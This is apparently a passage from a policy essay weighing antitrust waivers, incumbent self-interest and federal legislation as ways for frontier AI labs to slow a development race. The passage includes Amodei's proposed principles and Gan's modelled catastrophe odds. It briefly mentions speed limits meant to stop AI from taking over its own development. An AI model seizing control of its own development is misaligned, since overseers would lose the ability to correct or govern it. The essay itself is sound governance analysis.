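The case for a waiver depends on the race diagnosis. In a race, both labs want to wait but neither will do so alone. The law may prevent them from agreeing to wait, and a waiver would remove that obstacle. In the external-cost case, a waiver would achieve nothing, because neither lab wants the agreement it would permit.

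A narrow antitrust waiver would cover only what ending the race requires. It could let labs agree on tests, compute limits and inspections while leaving prices, customers and wages under ordinary law. It could also require a public agency to approve each agreement, which would lapse after a year or two unless the labs showed it had made their models safer. These conditions would help prevent cartels, but they would slow negotiations and require an agency with enough expertise to judge the agreements.

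Many competition lawyers oppose even that. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for a special exemption. Most respondents thought courts could already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, though many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep out competitors. Another argued that the major AI developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public, and that it would be best to regulate in advance.

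That last argument is close to the external-cost diagnosis. If labs won't protect the public even when they can cooperate, allowing them to cooperate won't solve the problem. Other respondents accepted that some cooperation is useful but didn't think the law prevented it. They thought labs could do most of it through a standards body that follows existing rules. This is convincing for common tests and shared research, but less so for a limit on the speed of development, which is the remedy the race diagnosis implies.

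One respondent questioned whether courts may weigh safety against competition at all after the 1978 ruling. If they may not, the defense that a speed limit is "reasonable" because it prevents accidents would fail. This is the best argument for a statute, although the respondent still preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily.

Guidance would probably be quicker than a statute. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Several respondents favored this. Labs could learn from such a letter what kind of agreement the government would accept, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs, so it would not have protected the labs from a class action like the one filed in September.

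### The charge that incumbents are protecting themselves

Other critics believe the labs want a slowdown because it would raise their profits. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to follow the rules and new ones would fail. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". On this view, the labs support pacing because they want less competition, not because of a race or an external cost.

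Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and calls the present market "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

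A leading lab has a special reason to like a common rule. In Gan's contest, a rule that delays every lab equally doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The leader would face less danger and keep its advantage, while the others would lose the chance to overtake it by racing harder.

This means we can't tell from Amodei's support for a common rule whether he is motivated by the danger or by Anthropic's position. Support from a lab that is clearly behind would be stronger evidence of a race. The rule could still be a good one, since labs that are behind would also benefit from the lower risk.

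A rule's effect on new companies depends on its design. Amodei wants regulation to cover all frontier AI companies in the United States, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. A law could exempt companies that use less than a set amount of compute, so that start-ups would face its costs only when they came close to the frontier.

Under the race diagnosis, new entrants are also a safety concern, which makes the labs' motives still harder to judge. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A lab could cite these figures to argue for keeping a competitor out. But under a common rule the probability is about 6 percent however many labs there are, because Gan assumes that extra labs moving at the same pace don't add to the total danger. If that assumption holds, a rule that binds all labs removes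 the safety argument for keeping competitors out.

### From voluntary steps to a law

A law that limited every lab's speed would make an antitrust waiver much less important, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary pact. Amodei preferred regulation for this reason in his September essay, but he argued that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

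In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely
- pacing the frontier

Risk assessments, tests and audits mainly address an external cost, because they can make one lab safer whatever its rivals do. The speed limits and pacing address a race. Embedded evaluators could help enforce either kind of rule. Amodei also asked for a regulator that could ban a release, which would create a penalty for breaches that the Accord lacks. According to thezvi, Amodei meant the five principles as a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

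Congress may find the first three principles easier to accept. The leading labs have already agreed to similar ones in the Accord, and an inspector can check an audit more easily than a lab's rate of progress. A law limited to those three would still be an improvement if it included penalties and set a safety standard for the audits to confirm. But each lab would gain as much as before by finishing first, and labs that wanted to slow down together would still need permission to agree to do so.
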